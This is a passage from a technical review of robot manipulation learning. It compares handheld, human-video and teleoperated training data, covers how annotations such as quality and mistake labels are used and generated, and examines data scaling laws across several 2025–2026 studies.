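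Each figure comes from 20 attempts with the best of three saved versions of the policy, so differences of one or two successes mean little. The gap between mixed and purely robot-free data is much too large to dismiss as chance. One operator with about 1,000 hours of experience made all the recordings, and the collection times exclude equipment setup. A novice might gain more from working without the robot, since teleoperation takes practice, but Chen and colleagues did not test that.

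### Post-training without a robot

Simple AI went further and removed all robot data from post-training. It post-trained two versions of each of three models, one on handheld recordings and one on teleoperated episodes. The tasks were wiping a stain, folding a shirt, putting a remote control into a box, and sorting fruit and vegetables. Each version attempted each task 40 times.

| Model | Handheld data | Teleoperated data |
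|---|---|---|
| StarVLA-QwenPI | 51.3% | 53.8% |
| π0.5 | 77.5% | 74.4% |
| LingBot-VA | 56.9% | 57.5% |

Over all three models, each kind of data led to 297 successes in 480 attempts. For any one model, a true difference of about ten percentage points could have gone unnoticed. The procedure was otherwise careful, with one person running the policy, another arranging the objects, and the policies tested in random order. The teleoperated episodes had the advantage of being recorded in the test room, where none of the handheld recordings were made.

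However, each task had 3,200 handheld episodes and only about 300 teleoperated ones. Simple AI also varied the number of handheld episodes for the remote-control task, using π0.5. Success was 37.5% with 400 episodes, 65% with 800, 70% with 1,600, 85% with 3,200 and 82.5% with 6,400. The 300 teleoperated episodes gave 77.5%. On this task, one teleoperated episode was therefore worth perhaps five to ten handheld ones, although some of that advantage must come from the familiar room.

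Handheld episodes are quicker to record. They lasted about 11 to 22 seconds, compared with 36 to 84 for teleoperated ones, and *HiFi-UMI* puts the total time per usable episode several times higher for teleoperation. But since there were more than ten times as many handheld episodes, they may well have taken more working time overall. Handheld recording clearly removed the need for a robot and for an assistant to reset the scene and watch for accidents. It also let several people record at once in different places, which is hard with one robot.

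The cameras are a likely reason that robot-free data sufficed here but failed in the SuperSuit test. Simple AI's policies received images only from the wrist cameras, and the robot carried the same gripper and cameras that the person had worn. Images from the head cameras were used only to reconstruct the movements. SuperSuit's policy also used a chest camera, which showed a person's arms during recording and a robot's arms during the test. Its joint readings and contact with objects also differed between recording and test, and Chen and colleagues did not separate these effects. Simple AI may also have benefited from having more data. Its researchers attribute their result to accurate recordings, but they did not test this by deliberately degrading the recordings.

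The handheld data still seems to have lacked some kinds of experience. LingBot-VA, which predicts future camera images and derives its actions from them, moved more fluently after training on handheld data, but it often needed several tries to grasp the remote control. It put the remote in the box in 42.5% of attempts, compared with 50% after training on teleoperation data. A related weakness lies in how people collect handheld data. Simple AI's device warns its wearer about blurred images or hands out of view, but not about situations that the current policy handles badly. *HIL-UMI* (2026) identifies this weakness and proposes checking new recordings against the policy during collection, so that people can record more situations that are unfamiliar to it.

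### Half an hour of video

Wang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of four tasks on 30 minutes of video from the glasses, without any robot data. The tasks were serving a croissant, restacking cups, watering flowers with two arms, and turning a crank. The robot succeeded in 92.5% of attempts, and in 75% when the policies were trained on only 15 minutes of video. The action-chunking policy that Zhao and colleagues introduced with ALOHA, trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation instead, succeeded in 51.2%.

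Much of that gap comes from the choice of policy. Wang and colleagues' policy receives an explicit description of where each object is relative to each hand, which the older policy has to infer from images. For a fairer test, they trained their own policy on teleoperated data for the croissant task. It succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 95% when trained on human video. They also trained it on mixtures of the two, keeping the total at 30 minutes, and success rose with the share of human video, from 72.5% to 77.5% and then 90%. In contrast to the SuperSuit result, replacing some of the video with robot data only made the policy worse.

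This is partly because a person needed 30 to 40 seconds to demonstrate a task by hand and 60 to 70 by teleoperation, so half an hour of video contained more demonstrations than half an hour of teleoperation. The hand movements were also smoother, with less waiting, and covered more positions on the table. An expert teleoperator with a better interface might narrow the gap.

Wang and colleagues also did what Levine warns against and hid the differences between person and robot. Their software erases the human arm from each image and draws a virtual gripper in its place. On the flower-watering task, a policy trained on the original images alone succeeded in 7.5% of attempts. Erasing the arm and marking the objects raised this to 20%. Even with images of the robot itself, which have no visual mismatch, success reached only 32.5%. The engineered description helped far more than it hurt, on this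 task at least, since adding the relative positions of hands and objects to the original images raised success to 85%. The full system reached 95%.

This approach limits what the robot can do. The policy treats a grasp as either open or closed, and the software assumes that an object never shifts in the hand once grasped. A task that involves rolling a pen between the fingers would break that assumption. Wang and colleagues also found that precision levels off at about a centimetre. These limits fit Levine's claim that a designed correspondence restricts what the policy can learn, although they were not a problem on the four tasks tested. The result also comes from a small amount of data, so it is weak evidence about whether a large model would do better with fewer built-in assumptions.

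### Short skills in many places

Robot-free recording is particularly useful for covering many places because the equipment fits in a bag. Cui and colleagues collected 20,365 demonstrations in 424 environments, totaling only 23.1 hours, or about four seconds each. They trained separate policies for picking up objects, for opening doors and drawers, and for closing them.

Each policy receives a point in space where the gripper should make contact. During training, software finds this point by working backwards. It looks for the moment when the fingers stop closing around an object, takes the point between them, and calculates where that point would have appeared in the earlier frames. If $A_t$ is the camera's pose at time $t$, and $p_c$ is the contact point as the camera sees it at the moment of contact, $c$, then

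$$p_t = A_t^{-1} A_c\, p_c.$$

When the robot runs, a person clicks on the object or a vision-language model locates it. In places and with objects absent from the training data, a Stretch robot succeeded on its first try 83% of the time at picking up, 81% at opening and 96% at closing. The picking policy also worked on three other robot arms with the same gripper, at success rates between 70% and 83%. A tracking error during recording would make both the contact point and the movement wrong, so Cui and colleagues discarded recordings where the phone had lost track of its position.

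On one of those arms, a version of π0.5 trained on the teleoperated DROID data picked up objects in 25% of attempts, compared with 79% for the contact policy. This is not a fair test of the two kinds of data, because π0.5 has to interpret a written instruction and can attempt many tasks, while the contact policy performs one skill and is given the object's location. But the result shows that a robot can perform a simple skill in unfamiliar places after training on no robot demonstrations. It is less clear how much a collection of four-second skills can contribute to a longer task like making a bed.

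### When human video helps a robot model

*EgoVerse* tests human video as a supplement to robot data, which is the role Levine accepts. Several laboratories and companies contributed 1,362 hours of video from 2,087 people doing 1,965 tasks. Punamiya and colleagues trained policies on human and robot data together and tested them on three robots in different laboratories, using the same scoring rules. Each task used in the robot tests had about 150 to 300 robot demonstrations, so the study does not show what human video can do alone.

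Adding human video improved performance by up to 30%, both in familiar settings and with new objects and surroundings. The exception was a robot with arms mounted at its sides, which got worse at loading a grocery bag. Punamiya and colleagues suspect that its build forced the operators to do the task differently from the people in the videos, so the policy learned a method from the human data that did not suit the robot. Levine describes this kind of mismatch.

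Eight hours of varied video from many places and video of people doing the task in a setting like the robot's each brought little benefit alone, but combining them helped. Two hours of the closely matched video were enough for the policy to benefit from two hours of varied video, and the benefit grew as the varied video increased to eight hours. The matched video seems to help the policy connect what people do with what the robot does, after which it can learn from people in other kitchens. Its role is similar to that of the 10 teleoperated episodes in the SuperSuit mixture, but it is cheaper to collect.

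A study from Levine's company challenges his prediction about stronger models. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, including Levine, reported in December 2025 that VLAs become able to learn from human video once their robot pretraining is broad enough. If better models only became better at telling human data from robot data, broader pretraining should have made the video less useful. Simple AI's results show no widening gap either. Handheld data did as well as teleoperation for π0.5, the most successful of the three models, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

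Robot data still matters in the emergence result, because the transfer depends on pretraining with it. Even a model post-trained without robot data, such as Simple AI's version of π0.5, may still depend heavily on earlier robot recordings. StarVLA-QwenPI is better evidence of what human data can do alone, because it started from a vision-language model that had not been trained to produce actions. Pretraining on 4,000 hours of data from a handheld device raised its success rate by 18.1 percentage points, to about 69%, with no robot demonstrations at any stage. The robot had the same grippers and cameras as the handheld device, so the result doesn't extend to video of bare hands.

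## What human labels add to the recordings

Roboticists call a recording "labelled" in two senses. In the first, the labels are the demonstrator's recorded actions, which the policy learns to predict. In the second, the labels are annotations that someone adds afterwards, such as the name of the task or a mark where a vegetable peeler slipped. A few minutes of peeling produce thousands of recorded actions but perhaps only a few dozen words of annotation.

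Annotations usually go in the policy's prompt, so the policy learns how people's movements vary with the annotation. When the robot runs, a person or another program can select among those movements by choosing the annotation.

### From the task name to a marked mistake

The most common annotation is the task instruction, which supplies what the cameras can't show, such as whether someone wants the dishes cleared or the table wiped. But a policy learns to use the instruction only if the recordings show different movements for different instructions in similar scenes. In Physical Intelligence's recordings of clearing tables, rubbish goes in the bin and dishes go in a tub, so a policy can predict the movement from the view of the table alone. Ai and colleagues found that their earlier models did poorly when told to put rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin. π0.7, which they trained with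 more detailed annotations, did significantly better.

Subtask descriptions break a long task into steps. For *METIS* (2025), a model for dexterous robot hands, annotators divided each video into consecutive intervals without gaps. They labeled each interval with its start and end frames, the action, the hand used and the object, if any. With labels like these, a policy can learn picking up a peeler and peeling as separate skills, and a second model can learn to choose the next step.

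Longer descriptions can help too, but the most useful kind depends on the task. In *How to Instruct Your Robot*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model write four descriptions of each segment, covering the motion, the scene, the arm's posture and the purpose of the step. With descriptions of the motion, a VLA closed a simulated toaster oven in 74% of attempts, up from 60% with task names alone. Descriptions of purpose lowered success on that task to 40% but gave the best average on another set of simulated tasks. Adding a small model that wrote a suitable description for each task raised average success by 5 percentage points on the set that included the toaster oven, without any new demonstrations.

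Labels for success and failure let engineers remove failed episodes before training. This can discard useful data, since a failed attempt to fold a shirt may contain a minute of good folding before the sleeve slips. A quality score separates excellent episodes from barely acceptable ones, and a label on the mistake shows which seconds went wrong. Some labels need no human judgement. Engineers can work out speed from the length of the episode, and *Dynin-Robotics* (2026) describes a smoothness label that a program calculates from the recorded actions.

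### Training on poor episodes and asking for good ones

π0.7 uses most of these annotations at once. Ai and colleagues give an example of a prompt that accompanies the camera images:

| Part of the prompt | Example | Where it comes from in training |
|---|---|---|
| Task | peel vegetables | A written description of the episode |
| Subtask | pick up the peeler | A written description of the segment |
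| Speed | 8000 | The episode's length in steps, rounded to the nearest 500 |
| Quality | 5 | A human score from 1 to 5 |
| Mistake | false | A human mark on the segment |
| Control mode | joint | The type of command, either joint positions or gripper poses |

The prompt can also include subgoal images, which are pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

These labels let Ai and colleagues train on recordings that many developers would discard. They used clumsy and failed demonstrations, recordings of earlier models during tests, and episodes in which a person took over from a policy, alongside good demonstrations from many kinds of robot in laboratories and homes. They also added public robot datasets, egocentric video and web data.

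To see why labels help, suppose that annotators have given each episode a quality score $q$. A policy that never receives the scores learns the overall mixture

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_{q=1}^{5} p(q \mid o)\,\pi(a \mid o, q),$$

where $p(q \mid o)$ is the share of recordings with score $q$ among those that look like the current situation. If 70% of the recordings of a half-folded shirt come from careless episodes, the policy will tend to continue carelessly about 70% of the time. With the scores in the prompt, it learns a separate $\pi(a \mid o, q)$ for each score, and the robot can run with $q = 5$ only. The careless episodes still contribute, because the same network learns from all of them how fabric looks and how it responds to a pull.

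When π0.7 runs, Ai and colleagues always ask it for quality 5 and no mistakes. They also ask it to finish faster than about 85% of the recordings of the task, by setting the speed to the 15th percentile of episode lengths.

During training, they leave out the speed, quality and mistake labels together 15% of the time, so that the policy also learns to act without them. This lets them exaggerate the labels' effect. Let $d_{\text{with}}$ be the direction in which the policy would refine its actions given the full prompt, and $d_{\text{without}}$ the direction when these labels are missing. Each refinement step can then follow

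$$d_{\text{with}} + \beta\,(d_{\text{with}} - d_{\text{without}}),$$

with $\beta$ between 1.3 and 2.2. This pushes the movement further towards whatever distinguishes fast, good episodes from average ones.

A score applies to the whole episode, so if a crooked final fold earns an episode a 2, the good grasp at its start gets a 2 as well. The mistake labels partly correct for this because annotators attach them to segments, though Ai and colleagues describe this annotation as coarse.

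### Laundry with and without the labels

Ai and colleagues tested the approach on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the operators' recordings by speed and fold quality, then formed training sets from the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and from all of them. They trained two models on each set, one with the speed, quality and mistake labels and one without. The larger sets had a lower average quality.

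Performance kept improving as the sets grew when the policy was trained with the labels, but adding weaker recordings without them could make the policy worse. Poor recordings can therefore be useful if they are labelled as poor, and labelling can replace some of the work of selecting data. However, the experiment covers only one kind of task, and all its recordings came from human operators, so it does not test what a policy gains from robots' own failures.

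Two further comparisons tested the full model against one version trained without the speed, quality and mistake labels and another trained without the autonomous data from earlier tests. They used four tasks: making espresso, building a cardboard box and folding two kinds of laundry. The full model did better than both versions on every task, with the largest gap in throughput. One would expect the labels to affect throughput, since a policy trained without them copies slow episodes as well as fast ones.

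The result without autonomous data is harder to interpret. Some of that data came from specialist models that had become very good at these same tasks through reinforcement learning. Removing the autonomous data took away excellent examples along with the failures, so the comparison does not show that the failures were useful.

Ai and colleagues also tested whether variety matters more than quantity. They trained one model without the 20% of their data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%. They tested both on short tasks for which they had not deliberately collected data. The model that lost the random 20% did significantly better, although both had the same amount of data. The varied portion may simply have contained more episodes that resembled the test tasks. They acknowledge that it is hard to say which tasks are truly new when the dataset is this large.

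### Smaller gains in an outside test

*What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested quality labels like π0.7's on three other policies, using 5,000 human demonstrations recorded in simulation, about 35 hours in total. A program scored each episode by the share of time steps in which the hand approached the object or the object moved towards its goal. The program then sorted the episodes into five equal groups and added each episode's group number to its instruction. After pretraining on these episodes, each policy trained on a small set of demonstrations for 24 new tasks.

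| Policy | Success without quality labels | Success with quality labels |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.4% | 58.0% |
| X-VLA | 25.8% | 27.8% |
| SmolVLA | 5.1% | 8.8% |

Yan and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, for nine comparisons in all. The labels helped in six, made no difference in one and hurt in two. For X-VLA, discarding the worse half of the data worked better than labelling it. On a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 78 of 240 attempts after pretraining with labels and in 76 after pretraining without them.

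These gains are much less impressive than the laundry result, but the conditions differed in ways that probably made the labels less effective. Yan and colleagues describe mostly hesitations and detours as the flaws in their recordings, while π0.7's data ranges from expert work to outright failure. Their automatic score also agreed only moderately with human judgement (rank correlation of 0.53 on 50 episodes), and it can undervalue necessary preparation or recovery from an error. Finally, each policy was trained further on its target tasks, which may have overwritten some of what it had learned from the labels.

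SmolVLA did worse when asked for the highest quality if its final training had left out the quality label, and better if the label had been included, even though every episode in that training had the same score. A developer who wants to ask for good work at run time may therefore need to keep the labels in every stage of training.

### Teaching a task by talking

A policy that follows step descriptions can learn a longer task from a person who gives it instructions instead of operating the robot. Ai and colleagues call this language coaching. When they told π0.7 only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and finished only part of the task. It did much better when a person gave it one step at a time, such as picking up the sweet potato and then opening the air fryer.

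The coaching sessions then become training data for a second model, which learns to replace the coach. Given the camera view, the overall task and the steps so far, it learns to predict the coach's next instruction. On five tasks, the robot worked about as well with this model as with a live coach, although nobody had steered a robot through any of them to collect data. Coaching adds only the order of the steps, so the policy must already be able to perform the movements for each one.

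It is unclear how much of the air-fryer task was already in the training data. After a long search, Ai and colleagues found two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with recordings from the public DROID dataset. They describe these as quite different from what π0.7 did. But The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the DROID clip shows an arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is close to the sweet potato task. Coaching still made new demonstrations unnecessary in this case, but it may work less well when a task needs a movement that no recording contains.

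### Annotations written by models

Subtask labels for large datasets now come mostly from vision-language models or from the datasets' original publishers. *PDRVLA* (2026) describes labels for 1.88 million episodes, about 20,000 hours. Where the original datasets lacked labels, a vision-language model wrote them from a small sample of the frames. People often check part of the output. In *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026), GPT-5.5 proposes the steps and then examines the images around each boundary to correct its timing. If the result fails a check, the model revises it once, and a person reviews anything still unresolved.

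Models are good at naming single actions. For *Physical Words* (2026), researchers labelled 500 random examples by hand, and GPT's labels matched theirs in 95% of cases. Most errors involved incidental movements. For example, the model might label a demonstrator's fingers tapping the table during a pause as pressing a button.

Labeling a whole recording correctly is much harder than getting a single label right. In *ProcVLM*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026) audited automatic annotations of 92,465 recordings and accepted a recording only if every description and boundary was correct. 49% passed. Single labels could still be highly accurate. If each label is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a recording with 14 labels is entirely correct with probability $0.95^{14} \approx 0.49$.

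Large models seem particularly weak at finding the boundaries between steps. Feng and colleagues counted a predicted boundary as correct if it fell within 5% of the video's length from the true one. GPT-5.4 scored 0.52 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.47, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and invented boundaries. A much smaller model that Feng's team trained for this task scored 0.69.

Recorded gripper movements can expose some of these errors. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SSC*, wrote a program that checks, among other things, whether the gripper closes during the interval labelled as picking something up. They applied it to BEHAVIOR-1K, a dataset of simulated household tasks, and found errors in the dataset's own annotations. One label said a poster was picked up in the first 8 seconds of a recording, but the gripper closed on it at about 26 seconds. The program can't catch a wrong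 object name, so a vision-language model has to check some details. On the 138 hardest cases, most of which were chosen because 13 models gave conflicting answers, the best model was right 86% of the time. The models did worst when two arms worked together to open or close a large container, such as a fridge.

Automated judgements of success from video are also unreliable in unfamiliar settings. In a test for *OSCAR* (2026) on 50 successes and 50 failures, GPT-5 agreed with human judgements on 78 of the 100 clips. It rarely passed a failure but missed about a third of the successes. A developer who used it to filter such data would lose those good episodes, and about one in eight of the episodes kept would still be a failure. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a model specifically to detect success. Its accuracy, averaged over successes and failures, was 95% on a type of robot seen in training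 but only 78% on recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots.

Quality scores, which π0.7's developers obtained from people, are harder still to automate. *RoboReward* (2026) compares models that score robot episodes out of 5. The best was off by 0.67 points on average, and GPT-5 by 0.81. Such errors would blur the difference between a 4 and a 5, which matters when prompting a robot to perform at the highest quality. Some errors were much larger, as when Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a 5 to a robot that had collapsed beside a closed drawer and a 2 to one that had pulled the drawer open.

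Some recordings do not show the outcome, so better models will not remove every error. Chen had one person label 200 videos that robot owners had published, and for 65 of them that person could not decide whether the robot had succeeded.

### What words cannot specify

Even a correct description leaves out much of what a robot needs. Ai and colleagues note that an instruction to open a fridge door does not specify how to grasp the handle, and that the look of a neatly folded T-shirt is hard to put into words. They therefore use subgoal images, which can show where the gripper should hold the handle or where the sleeves should lie. During training, many of these images are real frames from later in the same recording. When the robot runs, an image generator creates them from the current camera views and the step description. The generator also depends on annotation, and Ai and colleagues found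 that its images were worse when step labels were badly timed.

Neither words nor images specify grip force well. An annotator can write "gently", but that gives no number, and a grip that is gentle enough for an egg may be too weak to lift a full glass. A picture of a gripper around the glass looks nearly the same whether the grip is just firm enough or about to break it. π0.7's example prompt has no entry for force, and an annotator who has only the video could not fill one in reliably. *Physical Words* labels touch only where the recordings include touch readings. The policy has to learn how hard to grip from the recording itself, using force-sensor readings or traces in the actions, such as the gap between the positions of the leader and follower arms.

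## How performance grows with more demonstrations

Better labels make a fixed set of recordings more useful, but developers can also record more. They use scaling laws to estimate how much the extra recordings will help. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates performance to the amount of data, the size of the model or the amount of computation used in training. To find one for data, researchers train the same kind of model on, say, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 hours of recordings, test each model, and look for a simple curve that fits the results.

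Two kinds of curve fit most of the robot results. In a power law, the error $E$ shrinks by the same proportion whenever the amount of data $D$ grows by the same factor:

$$E = A\,D^{-\alpha}.$$

$A$ is a constant, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets the pace. Ten times as much data multiplies the error by $10^{-\alpha}$, so the error falls to 32% of its old value if $\alpha$ is 0.5, but only to 79% if $\alpha$ is 0.1. In a log-linear law, the error falls by the same amount each time:

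$$E = a - b \ln D.$$

Increasing the data tenfold then subtracts $b \ln 10$, or about $2.3b$. Under both laws, each extra hour of data helps less than the one before.

Studies define $D$ and $E$ differently. $D$ may count demonstrations, hours or rooms. $E$ may be the share of attempts in which a real robot fails, but in the largest studies it is the validation error, the gap between a policy's predicted actions and the demonstrator's on recordings kept out of training. Developers can calculate validation error without running a robot, so it is much easier to measure than the failure rate.

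### More of the same task

As people record more demonstrations of one task in similar conditions, a robot's success rate usually rises quickly and then levels off. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA called XR-2 to fold clothes. It succeeded in 34% of attempts with 30 hours of demonstrations, 84% with 120 hours and 82% with 160. They attribute the remaining failures to situations that arise only from the policy's own mistakes and so are missing from expert demonstrations. Another version of XR-2 improved from 58% to 93% after three rounds of training on recordings in which a person took over from the failing robot. Because that version started lower, its improvement does not show how much the same corrections would have helped the 84% policy.

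The number of demonstrations at which success levels off varies a lot. In the SuperSuit experiments, crate stacking was still improving at 410 teleoperated episodes. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025), a comparison of several policies on single tasks, reports that success often did not rise steadily with more episodes and sometimes fell. It attributes this to the more varied movements in larger datasets, which do not necessarily help the policy learn.

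### New places instead of more repetitions

A policy that folds one shirt well on one table may fail on another. Lin, Hu and colleagues measured how much data it takes to overcome this in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2025). They recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with UMI handheld grippers and ran more than 15,000 attempts on a robot. Their two main tasks were pouring from a bottle into a mug (with the cap on) and placing a computer mouse on its pad. Testers scored each step from 0 to 3 without knowing which policy they were watching, and the researchers rescaled the total so that a perfect run scored 1.

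The policies handled new objects better than new places. Policies trained on eight objects in one place scored about 0.8 on both tasks with new objects. When tested in new places, policies trained on one object in eight places scored 0.69 at pouring and 0.60 at placing the mouse.

Lin and colleagues then varied both together, recording in up to 32 places with different objects in each, and tested the policies in new places with new objects. Write $S$ for the score and $X$ for the number of training places. The gap to a perfect score followed a power law on each task:

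$$1 - S = 1.068\,X^{-0.579}\ \text{(pouring)}, \qquad 1 - S = 1.263\,X^{-0.683}\ \text{(mouse)}.$$

Part of this gain could have come from the larger number of demonstrations, since every new place added over 100. But variety mattered even when that number stayed the same. About 450 demonstrations from four places gave scores of 0.59 for pouring and 0.39 for the mouse, while the same number spread over 32 places gave 0.77 and 0.85.

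Adding demonstrations with the same places and objects soon stopped improving performance. In 16 places with four sets of objects each, the pouring score was 0.78 with 800 demonstrations and 0.73 with 6,400. The number of demonstrations needed before scores leveled off grew with the number of places, from 400 for 8 places to 1,600 for 32, or about 50 per place. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend recording 50 demonstrations in each of many places, with one set of objects per place.

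The researchers tried this recipe on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon. In eight new places, the policies succeeded in 88% and 90% of attempts, close to the 85% for pouring and 93% for the mouse task. Each figure comes from only 40 attempts, and results varied widely between places. Pouring worked in two of five attempts in one place and in all five in several others.

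Lin's policies handled entirely new places and objects even though, with one set of objects per place, their training data contained only 32 of the 1,024 possible combinations of the training places and objects. This goes against a common worry about physical variety. *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) argues that physical conditions multiply, so covering each material, position and camera angle separately does not cover their combinations. However, Lin's tasks were short, and the policies were tested only on tasks they had been trained on. Harder tasks may also need more than 50 repetitions per place. π0.7 did worse without its most varied data, which suggests, though less conclusively, that variety matters for many-task models too.

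Some developers now remove near-duplicate recordings from their data. In *Mind to Hand* (2025), the robot maker Astribot describes a program that draws the path of each gripper on a grid. If two recordings with the same instruction pass through nearly the same squares, the program discards one of them.

### How much accuracy costs

The number of demonstrations a task needs also depends on how precise the robot has to be. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation to push a square peg into a hole, with clearances from 4 to 10 millimetres. At each clearance, the failure rate fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations, with an exponent of 0.72 at 10 millimetres and 0.19 at 4. Halving the failure rate therefore takes 2.6 times as many demonstrations at the loosest fit and 38 times as many at the tightest.

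A second formula gives the number of demonstrations $N$ needed to reach a chosen success rate at clearance $P$:

$$\log_2 N = \frac{m}{P - c} + n.$$

As $P$ approaches the limit $c$, the required number grows without bound. For 70% success, the fitted values are $m = 14.95$, $n = 7.55$ and $c = 2.35$ millimetres. The paper does not give the base of its logarithms, but base 2 makes its two sets of fitted values agree. The formula gives about 730 demonstrations at 10 millimetres, 9,400 at 5, 100,000 at 4 and 1.6 billion at 3. The training sets the paper lists as examples contain 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, so the larger numbers are extrapolations.

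The limit $c$ depends on the whole system, including the cameras and the demonstrator. It rose to 3.85 millimetres without the wrist camera and fell to 1.27 millimetres with a different demonstrator. The original demonstrator, a program, stopped at the hole to realign the peg and succeeded in about 98% of attempts at a 5-millimetre clearance. The replacement pushed straight in and succeeded in only about half, but the researchers trained only on its successes. The realignment had made the original demonstrations ambiguous because similar images came with different actions, a problem that pauses also cause in human demonstrations.

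On tasks that require a tight fit, a better camera or a more direct demonstration can therefore raise the success rate to a level that no affordable number of extra recordings would reach. The exact values are less certain because each point comes from one training run, the reported success rate is the average of that run's three best tests, and the experiments involved no people or real robots.

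### GEN-0 and its 270,000 hours

The studies above trained policies for single tasks. In November 2025, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported a scaling law for pretraining. GEN-0, the predecessor of GEN-1 and GEN-1.5, was a family of models, the largest with at least 7 billion parameters. It was trained on 270,000 hours of manipulation in homes, warehouses and workplaces, 27 times the robot data used to train π0, and the company was adding over 10,000 hours a week.

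Generalist AI pretrained models on different amounts of this data, post-trained each one on 16 sets of tasks, and measured the validation error on those tasks. For sufficiently large models, the error followed

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $D$ is the number of action trajectories in the pretraining data and $D_c$ is a constant. This is the power law from the beginning of the section, with $A = D_c^{\alpha}$. The company says that it can use the formula to predict a model's error on handling clothes after pretraining on a billion trajectories. But it does not state the exponent, so outsiders cannot work out what that much data would buy.

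Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in pretraining, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. *The Curse of Precision* describes a similar effect on a much smaller scale. In a task that involved rolling a ball to a target, a small network's success rate stayed low and barely followed any trend as demonstrations were added, but a larger network's failures followed a power law almost perfectly. A plateau can therefore mean that the model is too small, so it doesn't prove that more data is useless.

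Generalist AI also tested its policies on robots in blind comparisons. More pretraining data raised the average success rate when post-training used only 5.6 hours of task data. But the best results, up to 99% on some tasks, came from combining all the pretraining data with more than 550 hours of task data.

### Twenty thousand hours of human video

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for a scaling law in egocentric video. Their full method trains a model in three stages. They first pretrain it on 20,854 hours of video, using software to estimate the wearers' hand movements. A short "mid-training" stage then uses about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data, covering 344 tabletop tasks that both people and robots performed in front of matching cameras. Finally, the model trains on teleoperated demonstrations of the target task, usually 100.

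The 4 hours of robot data matter most when task data is scarce. The model trained in all three stages, using a single robot demonstration and 100 matched human ones in the last, scored 0.88 out of 1 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing bottle caps. Versions that skipped either the large-scale pretraining or the mid-training failed at both tasks.

To isolate the effect of the video, Zheng and colleagues left out mid-training and pretrained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of it. They then post-trained each model on five tasks, including sorting cards and transferring liquid with a syringe, for a robot whose hands have 22 joints each. With more video, the average task completion score rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The score gives partial credit, such as 0.5 for picking a single card from the deck, so 0.71 is not a success rate.

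The validation error on human video fell along an almost perfect log-linear curve, which the paper gives as

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003 \ln D,$$

with $D$ in hours. That unit must be wrong. At 20,000 hours, $\ln D$ is 9.9 and the formula gives an error of −0.006, but an average of squared differences cannot be negative. With $D$ in thousands of hours, the formula gives 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000.

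Zheng and colleagues see no sign of diminishing returns in this range. Each doubling of the data does lower the error by the same amount, but each added hour helps less as the dataset grows. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours lowers the error by 0.0021, while the same reduction starting from 10,000 hours takes 10,000 more.

Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Motus2*, found the same kind of curve for stereo video, which two cameras record side by side. They trained on 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, keeping the same mixture of sources at each size, and fitted

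$$L = 0.101 - 0.005 \ln D.$$

Here the formula does work with $D$ in hours, counted before the researchers removed poor recordings. The two papers' error values can't be compared, because their models predict different descriptions of the hand and were tested on different recordings. The replication supports the shape of the curve, but only for prediction error, since Bi and colleagues did not test the four models on a robot. They did show that egocentric pretraining as a whole can greatly improve success on robot tasks. On five tasks, a model that started from a general video model never succeeded, while one that had also learned from egocentric video succeeded in 51% of attempts after the same task training.

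### What ten times the data buys

The table applies each formula to a tenfold increase in data. The 50% starting points for the peg are arbitrary, and both exponents for GEN-0 are assumptions.

| What grows tenfold | Measure | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training places for the mouse task, from 32 to 320 | Gap to a perfect score | 0.118 | 0.025 | 79% |
| Demonstrations of peg insertion, 10 mm clearance | Failure rate | 50% | 9.5% | 81% |
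| Demonstrations of peg insertion, 4 mm clearance | Failure rate | 50% | 32% | 35% |
| GEN-0's pretraining data, if $\alpha = 0.1$ | Validation error, relative | 1 | 0.79 | 21% |
| GEN-0's pretraining data, if $\alpha = 0.3$ | Validation error, relative | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Single-camera egocentric video, from 2,000 to 20,000 hours | Validation error | 0.0219 | 0.0150 | 32% |
| Stereo egocentric video, from 2,000 to 20,000 hours | Validation error | 0.0630 | 0.0515 | 18% |

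Any plan for collecting data depends heavily on the exponent $\alpha$. To halve GEN-0's error, Generalist AI would need about 10 times its data if $\alpha$ were 0.3, but about 1,000 times if it were 0.1. The company has 270,000 hours, so it could conceivably collect 2.7 million, but not 270 million.

### Lower error, but more success?

The scaling laws for the largest datasets describe validation error, so their practical value depends on whether a lower error means that a robot succeeds more often. Zheng and colleagues found that task completion rose as the error fell. But both changed with the amount of video, so the error may not have predicted task completion any better than the number of hours did.

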